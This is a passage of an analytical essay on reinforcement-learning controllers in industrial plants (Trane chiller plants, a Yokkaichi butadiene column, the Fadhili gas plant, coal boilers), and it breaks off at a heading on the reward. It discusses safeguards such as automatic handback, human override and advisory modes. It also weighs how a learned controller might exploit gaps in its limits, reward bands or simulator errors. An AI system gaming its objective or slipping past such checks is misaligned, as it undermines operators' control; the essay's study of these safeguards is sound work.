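Other fixes came from comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had used settings that the learned controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. The old rules also broke some of the sensor limits in normal operation, and some limits were so tight that both controllers kept violating them. Trane's experts agreed to relax these constraints.

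The baseline is a sensible but imperfect guide here. The plant had run that way without trouble, but under the old rules it may have used a risky setting only in the few conditions where it did no harm. An optimiser will use that setting wherever it saves energy.

Both of these methods find limits that are too tight. Conflicting limits leave the controller without a command, and an unnecessary limit makes the new controller miss a saving that the old rules achieved. Neither sign appears when a limit is missing. An engineer has to watch the plant and recognise that something is wrong, which is at least the kind of judgement the managers found easy.

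### Colder condenser water

BCOOLER often chose colder condenser water, which makes the tower fans use more power but the chillers use less. Whether total power use falls depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running.

The numbers below are for an invented plant with a 500-ton load on a day with a wet-bulb temperature of 60 °F. The tower equation has the same form as the one in Chervonyi and colleagues, and fan power follows the cube law. The chiller is assumed to save 4.5 kW, or 1.5%, for each degree the condenser water cools.

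| Fan speed | Condenser water | Fan power | Chiller power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76 °F | 4 kW | 300 kW | 304 kW |
| 60% | 69 °F | 13 kW | 269 kW | 282 kW |
| 80% | 66 °F | 31 kW | 255 kW | 286 kW |
| 100% | 64 °F | 60 kW | 246 kW | 306 kW |

Lowering the temperature from 76 °F to 69 °F increases the tower's power use by 9 kW and reduces the chiller's by 31 kW. Lowering it further to 64 °F increases the tower's power use by 47 kW and reduces the chiller's by only 23 kW, so a good controller should not learn that colder is always better.

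In the cases that Luo and colleagues plot, the old rules held the condenser water at one fixed setpoint. In the invented plant, a setpoint of 76 °F wastes about 22 kW on the day in the table because the fans could cool the water further using little extra power. On a humid day with a wet-bulb temperature of 72 °F, the same setpoint drives the fans to full speed, and letting the water warm up to 81 °F would save about 24 kW. The learned controller's advantage was that it could change the setpoint.

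The plot from the real plants has too few comparable points to quantify the saving, but the physics supports the conclusion that there was one. Nothing suggests that the controller was exploiting a gap in its limits.

The strategy may not have needed reinforcement learning. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a simulation study of four small cooling problems, classes condenser water as only weakly coupled in time, meaning that a choice made now hardly affects what the plant can do a few hours later. BCOOLER itself looked only 15 minutes ahead. A conventional optimiser with an equally good model of the plant could probably have found the same settings. BCOOLER's contribution was to learn its model from plant records.

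### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

BCOOLER used the 47 °F setpoint because two temperature sensors gave different readings. The chiller's control loop held the setpoint using its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher than the one on the supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. A 45 °F setpoint therefore produced a reading of 43 °F at the pipe. Raising the setpoint to 47 °F brought that reading to 45 °F and saved the energy used for the extra two degrees of cooling.

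Luo and colleagues describe this as the controller correcting for a badly calibrated sensor, which assumes that the pipe sensor was right. The table also includes the opposite case, which they don't report but which is inferred from their numbers.

| Faulty sensor | Setpoint | Chiller sensor | Pipe sensor | Actual water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's, reading 2 °F high | 45 °F | 45 °F | 43 °F | 43 °F |
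| Chiller's, reading 2 °F high | 47 °F | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Pipe's, reading 2 °F low | 45 °F | 45 °F | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Pipe's, reading 2 °F low | 47 °F | 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |

If the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the recorded water temperature met the limit under the new setting but the actual temperature did not. The readings from the two sensors are the same in both cases, and so are those from the energy meter, since warmer water takes less power to produce. More data of the same kind would not have helped the controller tell the cases apart.

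The sensors' locations alone probably don't explain the gap. Cold water warms a little as it flows through a warm building, so with one chiller running, the water in the pipe should have been slightly warmer than at the chiller's outlet, not colder. There is also some reason to suspect the chillers' sensors, because Luo and colleagues show records in which the gap between the two kinds of sensor changed suddenly when somebody recalibrated the ones in the chillers. Those records show that the chillers' sensors could drift, but not which sensor was wrong in the 47 °F episode, which a quick check with an accurate third thermometer could have settled.

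The engineers could have applied the 45 °F limit to both sensors, which would have protected the building whichever one was faulty. But this would not have shown which sensor was faulty, and if it was the chiller's, the extra limit would have given up a real saving. Another option is to raise an alarm when two neighbouring sensors differ by more than a degree, and send a technician.

Recalibration also creates a risk. Suppose the chiller's sensor is the faulty one and a technician fixes it. A setpoint of 47 °F would now produce 47 °F water, but the forecasts, which are based on weeks of old readings, would still predict 45 °F water in the pipe. The controller would break the limit until it learned the new relationship or the building's control system took over.

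### Tests before and during operation

The engineers had no accurate simulator of these plants during the trials, so they could not test a new model safely before giving it control. Ordinary accuracy scores misled them. The early model that ignored the controller's actions forecast power well, but it was useless for comparing actions, which is how the controller chooses between them.

They responded with tests similar to software unit tests. Each test takes a moment from the records, changes a single setting and checks whether the forecast changes as expected. One test starts with the chillers set to 42 °F and checks how the predicted energy use changes when the setpoint goes up or down by half a degree. The expected results came from cooling experts and the plant's history.

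The number of chillers was a good subject for such a test because a sound model has to predict that switching off the second chiller reduces power use at low load but increases it at high load. In records with a wet-bulb temperature between 55 °F and 60 °F, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less than one at about 800 tons. A lightly loaded chiller is inefficient, so splitting a small load between two wastes energy. At high load, a single chiller runs near its capacity, and a second one takes part of the load. Google's operators had learned to spread the load over more equipment, but that practice would have been wrong for these chillers at 200 tons.

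The team ended up with a few dozen relationships and a large number of automatically generated tests. They combined them into one score, the average gap between the predicted and the expected change, scaled so that the different relationships were comparable:

$$\text{score}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{relationships}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{examples}}\;\frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{\text{scale}}$$

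The engineers made this score, rather than forecast accuracy, the main test of whether a new model could run the plant. To improve the score, they cut down the inputs and gave different groups of forecasts their own inputs, so that the model's forecasts had to depend on the actions. They accepted that this sometimes made the forecasts less accurate.

The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. The engineers then discarded the records from the old rules, about ten times as much data as BCOOLER had produced, and trained only on BCOOLER's own data. They attribute the problem to the old rules always changing certain settings together, which made it impossible to tell from the records which setting had mattered.

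The unit tests guard only against model error, and only where an engineer already knows the answer. They could not have caught a faulty pipe sensor, because a rule such as "a higher setpoint uses less energy" holds even when a thermometer is wrong.

Once the controller was running, the team regularly compared its decisions with those the old rules would have produced. The building's control system automatically took back control of the plant if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. The developers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and an operator had to flip a switch before it could resume. Some of these handovers led the engineers to discover faults in the data, such as stuck sensors or readings in the wrong units.

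Even with an accurate simulator, Luo's team might still have needed to train on the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a controller trained in a calibrated simulation of a heating and power plant. In simulation, costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under the controller and 8.8 under the existing rules. In three days on the real plant, the controller did slightly worse than the rules on cost, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its error in the supply temperature was 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C under the rules. Three days is a short test, but Luo's team avoided this kind of failure by training on the plant itself.

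### How the trials measured the savings

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. The analysts left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted each group by the time the plant had spent in it.

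The sorting can change the estimated saving a lot. Suppose the old rules use 250 kW in cool hours and 500 kW in hot ones, while the learned controller uses 210 kW and 480 kW. If half of the old rules' hours but 60% of the learned controller's hours were cool, the raw averages would be 375 kW and 318 kW, an apparent saving of 15%. If both had run with 60% cool hours, the saving would be about 9%.

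This is much better evidence than a comparison with the previous year. The alternating days and the sorting deal with weather and load fairly well, and a chiller that slowly gets dirty affects both controllers about equally. *Energy-Efficient Cooling* (2023), a summary in the newsletter The Batch, therefore goes too far in saying that changes in temperature and equipment left the researchers unable to separate their system's effect from other factors.

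Luo and colleagues report no ablation, a test in which engineers remove one component and measure what is lost, because each version would have needed weeks of operation in varied weather. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving came from learning. The engineers had moved the choice of how many chillers to run from the neural networks to hand-written rules, because a decision that binds the plant for two hours does not fit a 15-minute forecast. Choosing this number well can save a lot of energy, so some of the 9% and 13% savings may have come from those rules, which Trane could have added to its old controller.

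The baseline was strong because Trane had tuned its rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, and the researchers expect larger savings compared with an average plant. But the trials took place between seasons, and the controller saved most in cool weather at low load. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves little to optimise. A plant uses much of its energy in those hours, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller than in the trials.

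Savings at one site also grew during its trial, which ran from July to early November 2021 with a pause in August. More training data, software fixes made during the trial, or the arrival of autumn might explain the increase.

The researchers give no margin of error for either figure. For comparison, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) measured a 20.9% saving from RL on a home heat pump, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3% (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). Three months of data from a large plant may well give a tighter estimate, but the difference between 9% and 13% should not be given much weight.

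The claim about comfort rests on a chart of how often sensor readings stayed within each limit. BCOOLER met the limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the old rules. The researchers do not report complaints or ask the occupants about their comfort.

### After the trials

By July 2022, Google had begun offering its cloud customers a service similar to its data centre controller, according to Bloomberg's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* (2022). There is little sign that BCOOLER itself went further. According to Rawat, field applications of RL outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and few are adequately documented.

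Trane has since put its effort into other systems. According to BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste*, it bought the Montréal company BrainBox AI at the start of 2025. BrainBox's software can reduce chiller output when a crowd leaves a building. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports a saving of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, based on the companies' own figures. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a form of model predictive control in which a neural network learns how the building's readings change over time, and the company claims savings of up to 19% in early tests. Trane's *Chiller plant control* (2026), a brochure for its standard product, still describes a program that its specialists write for each building.

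The amount of engineering may be one reason. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked, and much of their effort went into limits, sensors and tests specific to one plant. Some of the work carried over, as a checklist of data faults from the first site made the second site's data much quicker to clean up. But *Building2Building* (2026) notes that controllers trained for one building rarely work in another, and it cites a review of more than a hundred field deployments that found inconsistent savings and little reporting of installation costs. Luo and colleagues do not report that cost either, so a building owner cannot tell from their results how long a 9% saving would take to pay for the work.

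## A butadiene distillation column in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller took over a job that operators still did by hand, whereas BCOOLER replaced control rules that could already run a chiller plant by themselves. Since 2022, the Yokkaichi controller has set two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems.

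Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura said the company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work because it did not want to replace ordinary controllers that already worked well. Operators of the column had been adjusting the two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa sponsored this coverage, and almost all other public information about the column comes from Yokogawa or ENEOS Materials.

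### Three goals for two valves

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat at the bottom turns some of the liquid into vapour, which becomes richer in the more volatile substance as it rises. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves the column, and the rest, the reflux, runs back down and purifies the rising vapour. More reflux improves purity but takes more heat, because the column has to boil it again.

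Separating substances with similar boiling points, as at Yokkaichi, takes a lot of heat. Let $\alpha$ be the relative volatility, which measures how much more readily one substance evaporates than the other, and $x_F$ the share of the more volatile one in the feed. For a simple two-part mixture that enters as boiling liquid, the least vapour $V$ that can yield an amount $D$ of nearly pure top product is

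$$\frac{V_{\min}}{D}\approx 1+\frac{1}{(\alpha-1)\,x_F}$$

Separating an even mixture requires boiling off at least 3 units of vapour for each unit of product if the relative volatility is 2, and at least 21 units if it is 1.1. This is why the heat supply matters so much in a separation like theirs, although the companies do not give the relative volatility for their column.

The heat also moves the liquid level. If $M$ is the mass of liquid at the bottom of the column, then

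$$\frac{dM}{dt}=L-B-\frac{Q_{\text{waste}}+Q_{\text{steam}}}{\lambda}$$

Here $L$ is the liquid running down from above, $B$ is the liquid draining out, the two $Q$ terms are the heat supplies, and $\lambda$ is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram. Waste heat from other parts of the plant costs almost nothing, but the supply varies. When it drops, less liquid boils off and the level rises. Steam is available on demand but takes fuel to make. Rain and snow also cause trouble by suddenly cooling the column.

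The operators could have held the level fairly easily by relying on steam, but that would have left waste heat unused. Relying on waste heat would have saved fuel but made the level less steady, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that changes in level can harm the product's quality. Boiling more than necessary would have protected the purity but used more heat. No public account identifies what flows through the two valves, though one may admit waste heat and the other steam.

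Earlier attempts to automate the valves at the plant had failed, which Yokogawa (2022) attributes to the limits of the existing methods. PID loops work poorly when several disturbances occur at once or when targets change often. Advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to supply setpoints to the PID loops, works poorly with rapid evaporation and with large changes in raw materials or equipment.

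This is a vendor's explanation for why customers need its new product. Yokogawa also had a simulator of the column good enough to train a controller, and engineers could have used it to design a better predictive controller, but nobody reports trying this. Reiter and colleagues found that model predictive control usually did better than reinforcement learning when it had a good model. The column therefore shows that a learned controller could replace manual work, but it doesn't show that the job required learning.

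### What the controller had to maximise

The algorithm is factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming is an older method that discourages large changes of policy during training. In each round it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

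where $\bar\pi$ is the policy from the round before and $\eta$ sets how freely the new one may depart from it. A lucky run in the simulator then cannot change the controller's behaviour very much. The kernel part lets the algorithm apply what it learned in one state to similar states. The factorial part splits the decision between the valves. If each valve has 20 possible positions, there are 400 combinations but only 40 single positions to evaluate.

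These features help the algorithm learn from few trials. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, says the number is about 30. The penalty on change slows the policy's movement during training, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous valve position.

In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, calls the design of the reward ($r_t$ in the formula) the key to reinforcement learning and credits the reward with much of the controller's reliability. But neither that announcement nor the companies' other accounts of the column specify the reward. The papers Yokogawa cites for the algorithm concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant, so a formula from them would not establish what the butadiene controller was maximising.

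The most specific public detail is how closely the controller holds the level. Plant staff told Yokogawa that it stays within 5% of the target level and that they would like to reach about 2%. They did not say whether this means 5% of the target or 5 points on the gauge. If the target is 50% on the gauge, 5% of the target allows a range of 47.5% to 52.5%, while 5 points allows 45% to 55%.

It is also unclear whether the band is a constraint, part of a weighted reward, or just a description of how well the controller performs. This invented example of three ways to run a distillation column shows why the difference matters. The last three columns of the table give the score under three possible objectives, where lower is better.

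| Option | Steam used | Level above target | Steam only, with a 5-point limit | Steam plus 2 per point | Steam plus 2 per squared point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 points | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 4 points | 80 | 88 | 112 |
| C | 70 | 6 points | Not allowed | 82 | 142 |

The first objective selects B, the second selects C, and the third selects A. Engineers could describe all three objectives as saving steam while keeping the level stable.

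Without the reward, a reader cannot judge how much purity or level stability the controller would give up to save a tonne of steam. People outside the companies also cannot tell whether a surprising valve move was a clever way of meeting the stated goals or a sign that the goals left something out. The limits are missing too, so it is unclear which of the three goals the controller was allowed to compromise.

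### Risk avoidance and performance

Three Japanese ministries and agencies responsible for industry, fire protection and labour issued *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) through their Liaison Council on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The council asks companies to state what the whole system must achieve, then what the machine-learning component must achieve, and finally what this requires of the data, the model and its maintenance. It divides the requirements for the machine-learning component into risk avoidance (preventing harm to people and property) and performance (productivity).

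The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the entry for Yokogawa and JSR:

| Type | Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never exceed the equipment's safe operating limits | Keep commands within a range that corresponds to those limits |
| Risk avoidance | Give stable output in varied conditions | Keep the accuracy of its operating values above a set level |
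| Performance | Use energy more efficiently than before | Keep energy efficiency indicators above a set level |

The entry does not give the limits or levels. The table omits product quality, although the general aims above it include saving energy "while maintaining quality". A controller could meet all three rows while letting the butadiene become less pure. The engineers must have handled purity somewhere, perhaps in the reward, but the entry does not show where.

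The first row also replaces a limit on an observation, the level, with a limit on an action, the valve opening. A valve opening of 60% may be safe for ten minutes but flood the column after three hours, so keeping the level safe still requires a prediction or a separate device that reacts to the level.

The council's guideline gives a general example of a controller that optimises a plant's operation. In that example, independent emergency systems provide the main protection, so the learned part has to meet only a low safety standard. The council adds that each plant needs its own assessment. It also suggests restricting the controller's output, because pushing a process to its limit may make it unstable.

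Companies do not have to follow the guideline. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency told local fire authorities that its notice about the revised version, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), was advice. Yokogawa reports that Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project for the company, and Masataka Masutani, a manager at JSR, had worked together on the committee that drafted the guideline. They therefore probably understood its requirements well, but they were also assessing their own work against a standard they had helped to write.

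In the Yokogawa and JSR entry, the system only makes recommendations, and an operator judges each one and decides what to do. The system in the entry for ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks sends commands straight to the plant. The council's assessment method depends partly on whether a person can prevent harm, so the assessment had to change when the column's operators stopped approving each move. Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company checked the model with reference to the guideline, but he does not describe an assessment of direct control.

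### Valve moves that nobody had thought of

Plant staff told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways that "humans would never think of", and that people can learn from watching it. One of them said that during the first 35 days of direct control, operators called him several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. He said they were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. They have since become comfortable with it.

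Neither he nor anyone else describes any of these moves, so it is not known which valve moved, how far, in what conditions or with what result. The Google operator who spoke of colder water in winter gave few details, but he identified the strategy. At Yokkaichi, the only evidence that the strategies existed is the operators' word, though they can be believed when they say they were surprised.

Moving both valves together may be part of the explanation. The staff said that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time but the controller can. Suppose a hypothetical column has 300 kW of extra waste heat available, and evaporating a kilogram of its liquid takes 400 kJ. If an operator opens the waste heat valve and reduces the steam five minutes later, an extra 0.75 kg boils off every second, or 225 kg in total. If the bottom of the column holds 4,500 kg, the level falls by 5%. A controller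 that makes both changes at once keeps the level steady. An operator could understand this move immediately, even if they couldn't copy it.

The controller might also use the liquid as a buffer. When plenty of waste heat is available, it could boil more than it needs and let the level fall, then let the level recover when the supply drops instead of adding steam. If the reward treats every level within the band as equally good, the controller loses no reward by doing this. An operator used to steering the level back to the middle would see it drift and might well call someone. This is only a guess, but it fits the little that the staff have said.

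Another possibility is that some of the moves served no purpose. A controller trained on a simulator can learn movements that neither help nor hurt there, such as opening a valve slightly and closing it again, but that would wear out the valve on a real column. The public accounts do not report the number of valve movements before and after the controller took over, which would help show whether this was happening.

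Human override protects a plant less well when using it would end a demonstration that both companies want to succeed. The operators who called could have stopped the controller, but they asked permission instead. They had some reason to hesitate, because the project needed at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control to count as a success, according to Chemical Processing. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually during the 35 days, so the calls did not lead to a stop. The operators may have received good explanations when they called.

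### From the simulator to the valves

The controller went through a series of checks before it could move the valves itself, and each could reveal a different kind of fault. It first trained in a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design information and operating data. There it could make its worst mistakes without spoiling any butadiene, but it also learned whatever errors the simulator contained.

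Engineers from both companies then reviewed the model's commands, their safety and the likely energy savings. Sakura said that if the behaviour was hard to explain or the benefit was unclear, they trained the model further, according to Control Global. He did not say how often this happened or what they changed. More training with the same reward and simulator could easily produce the same behaviour, so they may have had to correct the simulator, add a limit or rewrite the reward.

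The engineers next tested the controller on real plant data from the past year. According to Yokogawa, they checked whether it was stable and what it did at times when problems had occurred. A year of records covers both summer and winter, and includes real disturbances that the engineers may not have thought to simulate.

Recorded data cannot show what the controller's own commands would have done. Suppose the operators opened a valve to 40% at 2 p.m. and the level stayed steady, but the controller proposes 55%. The records don't contain the level that would have followed a setting of 55%. Engineers can see that the proposal is unusual and estimate its effect with the simulator, but the records help less the more unusual the proposal is.

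Advisory mode was meant to close this gap. For six months the controller made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system, so the real column responded to the AI's choices only after a person had approved them. The engineers checked whether the product met its specification and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the advice.

Running a controller whose recommendations operators can reject is a good test of its ordinary behaviour but a weaker test of unexpected strategies, because operators can refuse the moves that surprise them, and the plant then produces no evidence about those moves. The companies do not report how many recommendations the operators rejected, or whether anybody later studied them.

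Even a few refusals can prevent a fair test of a strategy that takes several steps. If the controller plans ten moves over two and a half hours, and operators independently accept each move with 95% probability, they will carry out the whole sequence only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. With 90% acceptance, this falls to 35%. A move that looks wasteful may help only after the next one is made, so accepting the first and refusing the second can give a worse result than ignoring the controller altogether.

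The telephone calls came after the six months of advisory mode. If operators had already seen all of the controller's usual moves, little should have alarmed them. Perhaps the anxious operators had not worked many shifts during the trial, or perhaps a strange recommendation is less worrying than a valve that moves by itself. The controller may also have behaved differently once nobody was filtering its commands, because it was then responding to column states created by its own earlier moves.

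In the final stage, the controller set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. Alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks that block unsafe actions or shut equipment down, and operators could return to the old way of running the column at any time. Sakura said a key principle was that the AI was never the only safety barrier. These protections would stop the column from reaching a dangerous state. But like the automatic checks in Google's data centres, they would miss a strategy that broke no written limit, such as one that wore out a valve.

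The fallback may also weaken over time. Before 2022 the operators made about 96 adjustments a day, and now they hardly make any. In *スマート保安事例集*, a collection of plant-safety case studies from Japan's industry ministry (METI), the power company Kansai Electric worries that automating routine work will erode the skills staff need in an accident. The same could happen at Yokkaichi, where the baseline controller is a person.

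### Rejecting the inexplicable and welcoming the new

ENEOS engineers sent back behaviour that they found hard to explain, while the plant's staff praise the controller for doing things that no human would think of. These attitudes are consistent if the engineers could understand a move after seeing it, even if they would not have predicted it. The simultaneous valve movement above, for example, is easy to explain with a mass balance. The unexpected strategies that reached the column were presumably ones the engineers could explain.

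Insisting on an explanation helps separate real improvements from simulator errors. An odd move that saves steam in a simulator may work because the column really behaves that way or because the simulator is wrong. Suppose training produces 100 odd strategies, of which 20 are real improvements and 80 exploit errors in the simulator. Engineers find a convincing explanation for 15 of the real improvements, but also accept a mistaken explanation for 10 of the others. Real improvements then make up 60% of the 25 strategies that pass the review, compared with 20% of the original 100.

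The rule also makes the review in this example discard five improvements that would have worked, and these are the strategies furthest from what engineers already know. For a column full of flammable hydrocarbons, this loss seems acceptable. The ten errors that passed the review are more worrying, because people are good at inventing reasons for something that appears to save money.

In their guideline, the ministries are more permissive about software that gives early warning of faults. They accept a correlation that nobody can explain, as long as safety is ensured and the user and vendor agree. This makes sense for a warning, because a false alarm usually just leads to an inspection. But a controller that acts on an unexplained correlation changes the plant, which may stop the correlation from holding.

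Explanations are also less valuable if the engineers get them by retraining the controller until it behaves in familiar ways. Each round of retraining adds their opinion of good behaviour to the design, even though the written objective doesn't include it. The finished controller might then be easy to explain mainly because it has lost the strategies that differed most from the operators' own. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's advantages but does not say what form the explanations take.

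Trying a smaller version of an unusual move on the real column would be a better test than either explanation or approval. Engineers could let the controller move a valve by a quarter of the calculated amount, compare the result with the prediction, and increase the amount if the two agreed. They could have done this during the advisory period, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

### 840 hours, 40% less steam and four years of use

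The first run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that the column made no off-spec product in that time. After maintenance and a refinement of the model, the controller resumed control in April. It ran for about a year, in outdoor temperatures that differed by about 40 °C between summer and winter, before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that it had been in use for more than four years without any problems caused by the model.

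The 35-day run alone is weak evidence that quality improved. Chemical Processing notes that the column already met its specification most of the time, apart from occasional short upsets. If upsets used to occur at random, once every two months on average, the old operators would also have had a 56% chance of going 35 days without one. Their chance of going a whole year without one would have been less than 1%. Yokogawa says the longer test eliminated off-spec product, which would be strong evidence if the companies had published how often upsets occurred before.

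The saving of about 40% is relative to the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a note to Yokogawa's announcement. If the column also uses steam for other purposes, its total steam use fell by a smaller percentage. For example, if the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% saving on those 4 tonnes would cut the total by 16%. Later accounts, including the one in Control Global, give the 40% figure without this explanation.

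It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from the controller. The companies compare it with earlier manual operation but do not say which months they used, or how they allowed for differences in production, weather and the supply of waste heat. If a neighbouring unit had started to release more waste heat, the column would have needed less steam under any controller. Tanoguchi described a similar difficulty at one of Yokogawa's own factories, telling Hydrocarbon Processing that a measure of energy saving was hard to define because electricity use depends on temperature and load.

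Luo and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between controllers from day to day. ENEOS could similarly have returned the column to manual control for a few days each month, but that would have given the operators more work, put the product at risk, and interrupted the continuous run that the companies wanted to show.

The accounts differ slightly on whether the controller needed changes after maintenance. Yokogawa says the same model could remain in use even after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa also reports in its customer story that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old version would have worked and the engineers chose to improve it anyway, or the claim may refer to a different shutdown. The ministries' guideline recommends updating the model whenever equipment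 changes.

Four years of routine use is the most persuasive part of the record. ENEOS sells the butadiene to tyre makers, so it would soon have noticed impurities, and operators could have switched the controller off if they disliked it. This long use suggests that none of the unexpected strategies caused serious trouble, although ENEOS may have left out problems when it presented at its supplier's conference. It doesn't show that the steam saving was exactly 40% or that the unexpected strategies contributed to it.

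### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a larger process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that Yokogawa and the oil producer Aramco have commissioned several AI agents at the Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. Each agent is a learned controller, and together they run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and both gases can cause corrosion, so the plant must remove them before selling the natural gas.

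The raw gas rises through a column while a solution of amines, chemicals that bind acid gases, runs down it. The solution then goes to a second column, where steam heats it and drives the acid gases off. Pumps send the cleaned solution back to the first column. Circulating more solution removes more acid gas but takes more steam and electricity. Heating the solution for longer cleans it better, so each litre can absorb more on its next trip, but this also takes more steam.

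The two choices depend on each other. If the plant has to remove $G$ units of acid gas and each unit of amine picks up $\Delta$, the required circulation is $F=G/\Delta$. The figures below are for an invented plant that has to remove 100 units.

| Cleaning of the amine | Acid gas per unit of amine | Amine circulation | Steam per unit of amine | Total steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.40 | 250 | 1.00 | 250 |
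| Moderate | 0.45 | 222 | 1.05 | 233 |
| Thorough | 0.50 | 200 | 1.40 | 280 |

Moderate cleaning uses the least steam. But an agent rewarded only for reducing the circulation it controlled would do best when the other agent cleaned the amine thoroughly, which uses the most steam. Giving all the agents one shared reward avoids this conflict but makes it harder for each agent to learn which part of the result came from its own actions. Engineer Live does not say which approach Yokogawa took, how many agents there are or what each of them controls.

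In the article's preliminary results, amine and steam consumption fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%. Operators also reported steadier operation and fewer manual interventions. "Amine consumption" could mean either the amount in circulation or the amount the plant has to buy to replace losses. The article doesn't give the baseline, the length of the test, or a method for separating the agents' effect from the effects of changes in the gas or the weather.

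Also missing is the purity of the treated gas, which is the reason the unit exists. Suppose the limit for hydrogen sulphide is 4 parts per million and the operators used to aim for 1 to be safe. Agents that let it rise to 3.5 would save amine and steam while still meeting the specification. Aramco might consider this an improvement, since it had been paying for purity it did not need. But the plant would have less margin when the composition of the raw gas suddenly changed. Without purity figures from before and after, a reader cannot tell how much of the saving came from better coordination and how much from a thinner margin.

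Yokogawa again trained the agents in a detailed simulator and introduced them one subsection of the unit at a time. The plant's existing control system and interlocks remained in place. Engineer Live does not mention an advisory period like the six months at Yokkaichi. It says that FKDPP needs no predefined model, which is true only in the sense that the trained agents do not use one during operation. The simulator they learned in is itself a model, and its errors can affect what they do.

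The article also claims that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but reports no test of this. It does not describe any strategy that surprised the operators. Either the agents have found none, or the people at Fadhili have not yet discussed them publicly.

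## Coal-fired boilers: efficiency against emissions

DeepThermal is a learned controller that advises the operators of coal-fired boilers in China. Unlike Yokogawa, its developers published their reward and most of the algorithm. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that four power plants have installed the controller. The developers worked for the e-commerce company JD, whose smart-cities business sold the product, and all the test results come from them.

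### How much air a boiler needs

In a coal-fired power plant, mills grind the coal to powder, and fans blow it and air into a furnace through 20 to 48 openings. The coal burns as a large fireball, whose heat turns water into steam for the turbine. Zhan and colleagues count 70 to 100 settings that affect combustion, including the coal feed and an air valve at each opening. They report that most coal plants still rely heavily on operators' experience to choose these settings.

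Coal and air never mix perfectly, so if the fans supplied exactly as much oxygen as the coal needs, some of the fuel would leave the furnace unburned as carbon in the ash or partly burned as carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas. Operators therefore supply extra air, but this air enters cool and leaves hot, carrying heat up the stack. More oxygen in the flame also tends to produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which cause smog and acid rain.

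Plants can remove NOx after the boiler. In one method, described by the US government energy laboratory NETL, the plant injects ammonia into the flue gas and a catalytic reactor converts the NOx into nitrogen and water vapour. Zhan and colleagues measured NOx at the Chinese plants before it reached the reactor, so a rise in their figure mainly means that the plant needs more ammonia, as long as the reactor can convert the extra NOx.

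### A weight of 0.8

The reward combines the two goals:

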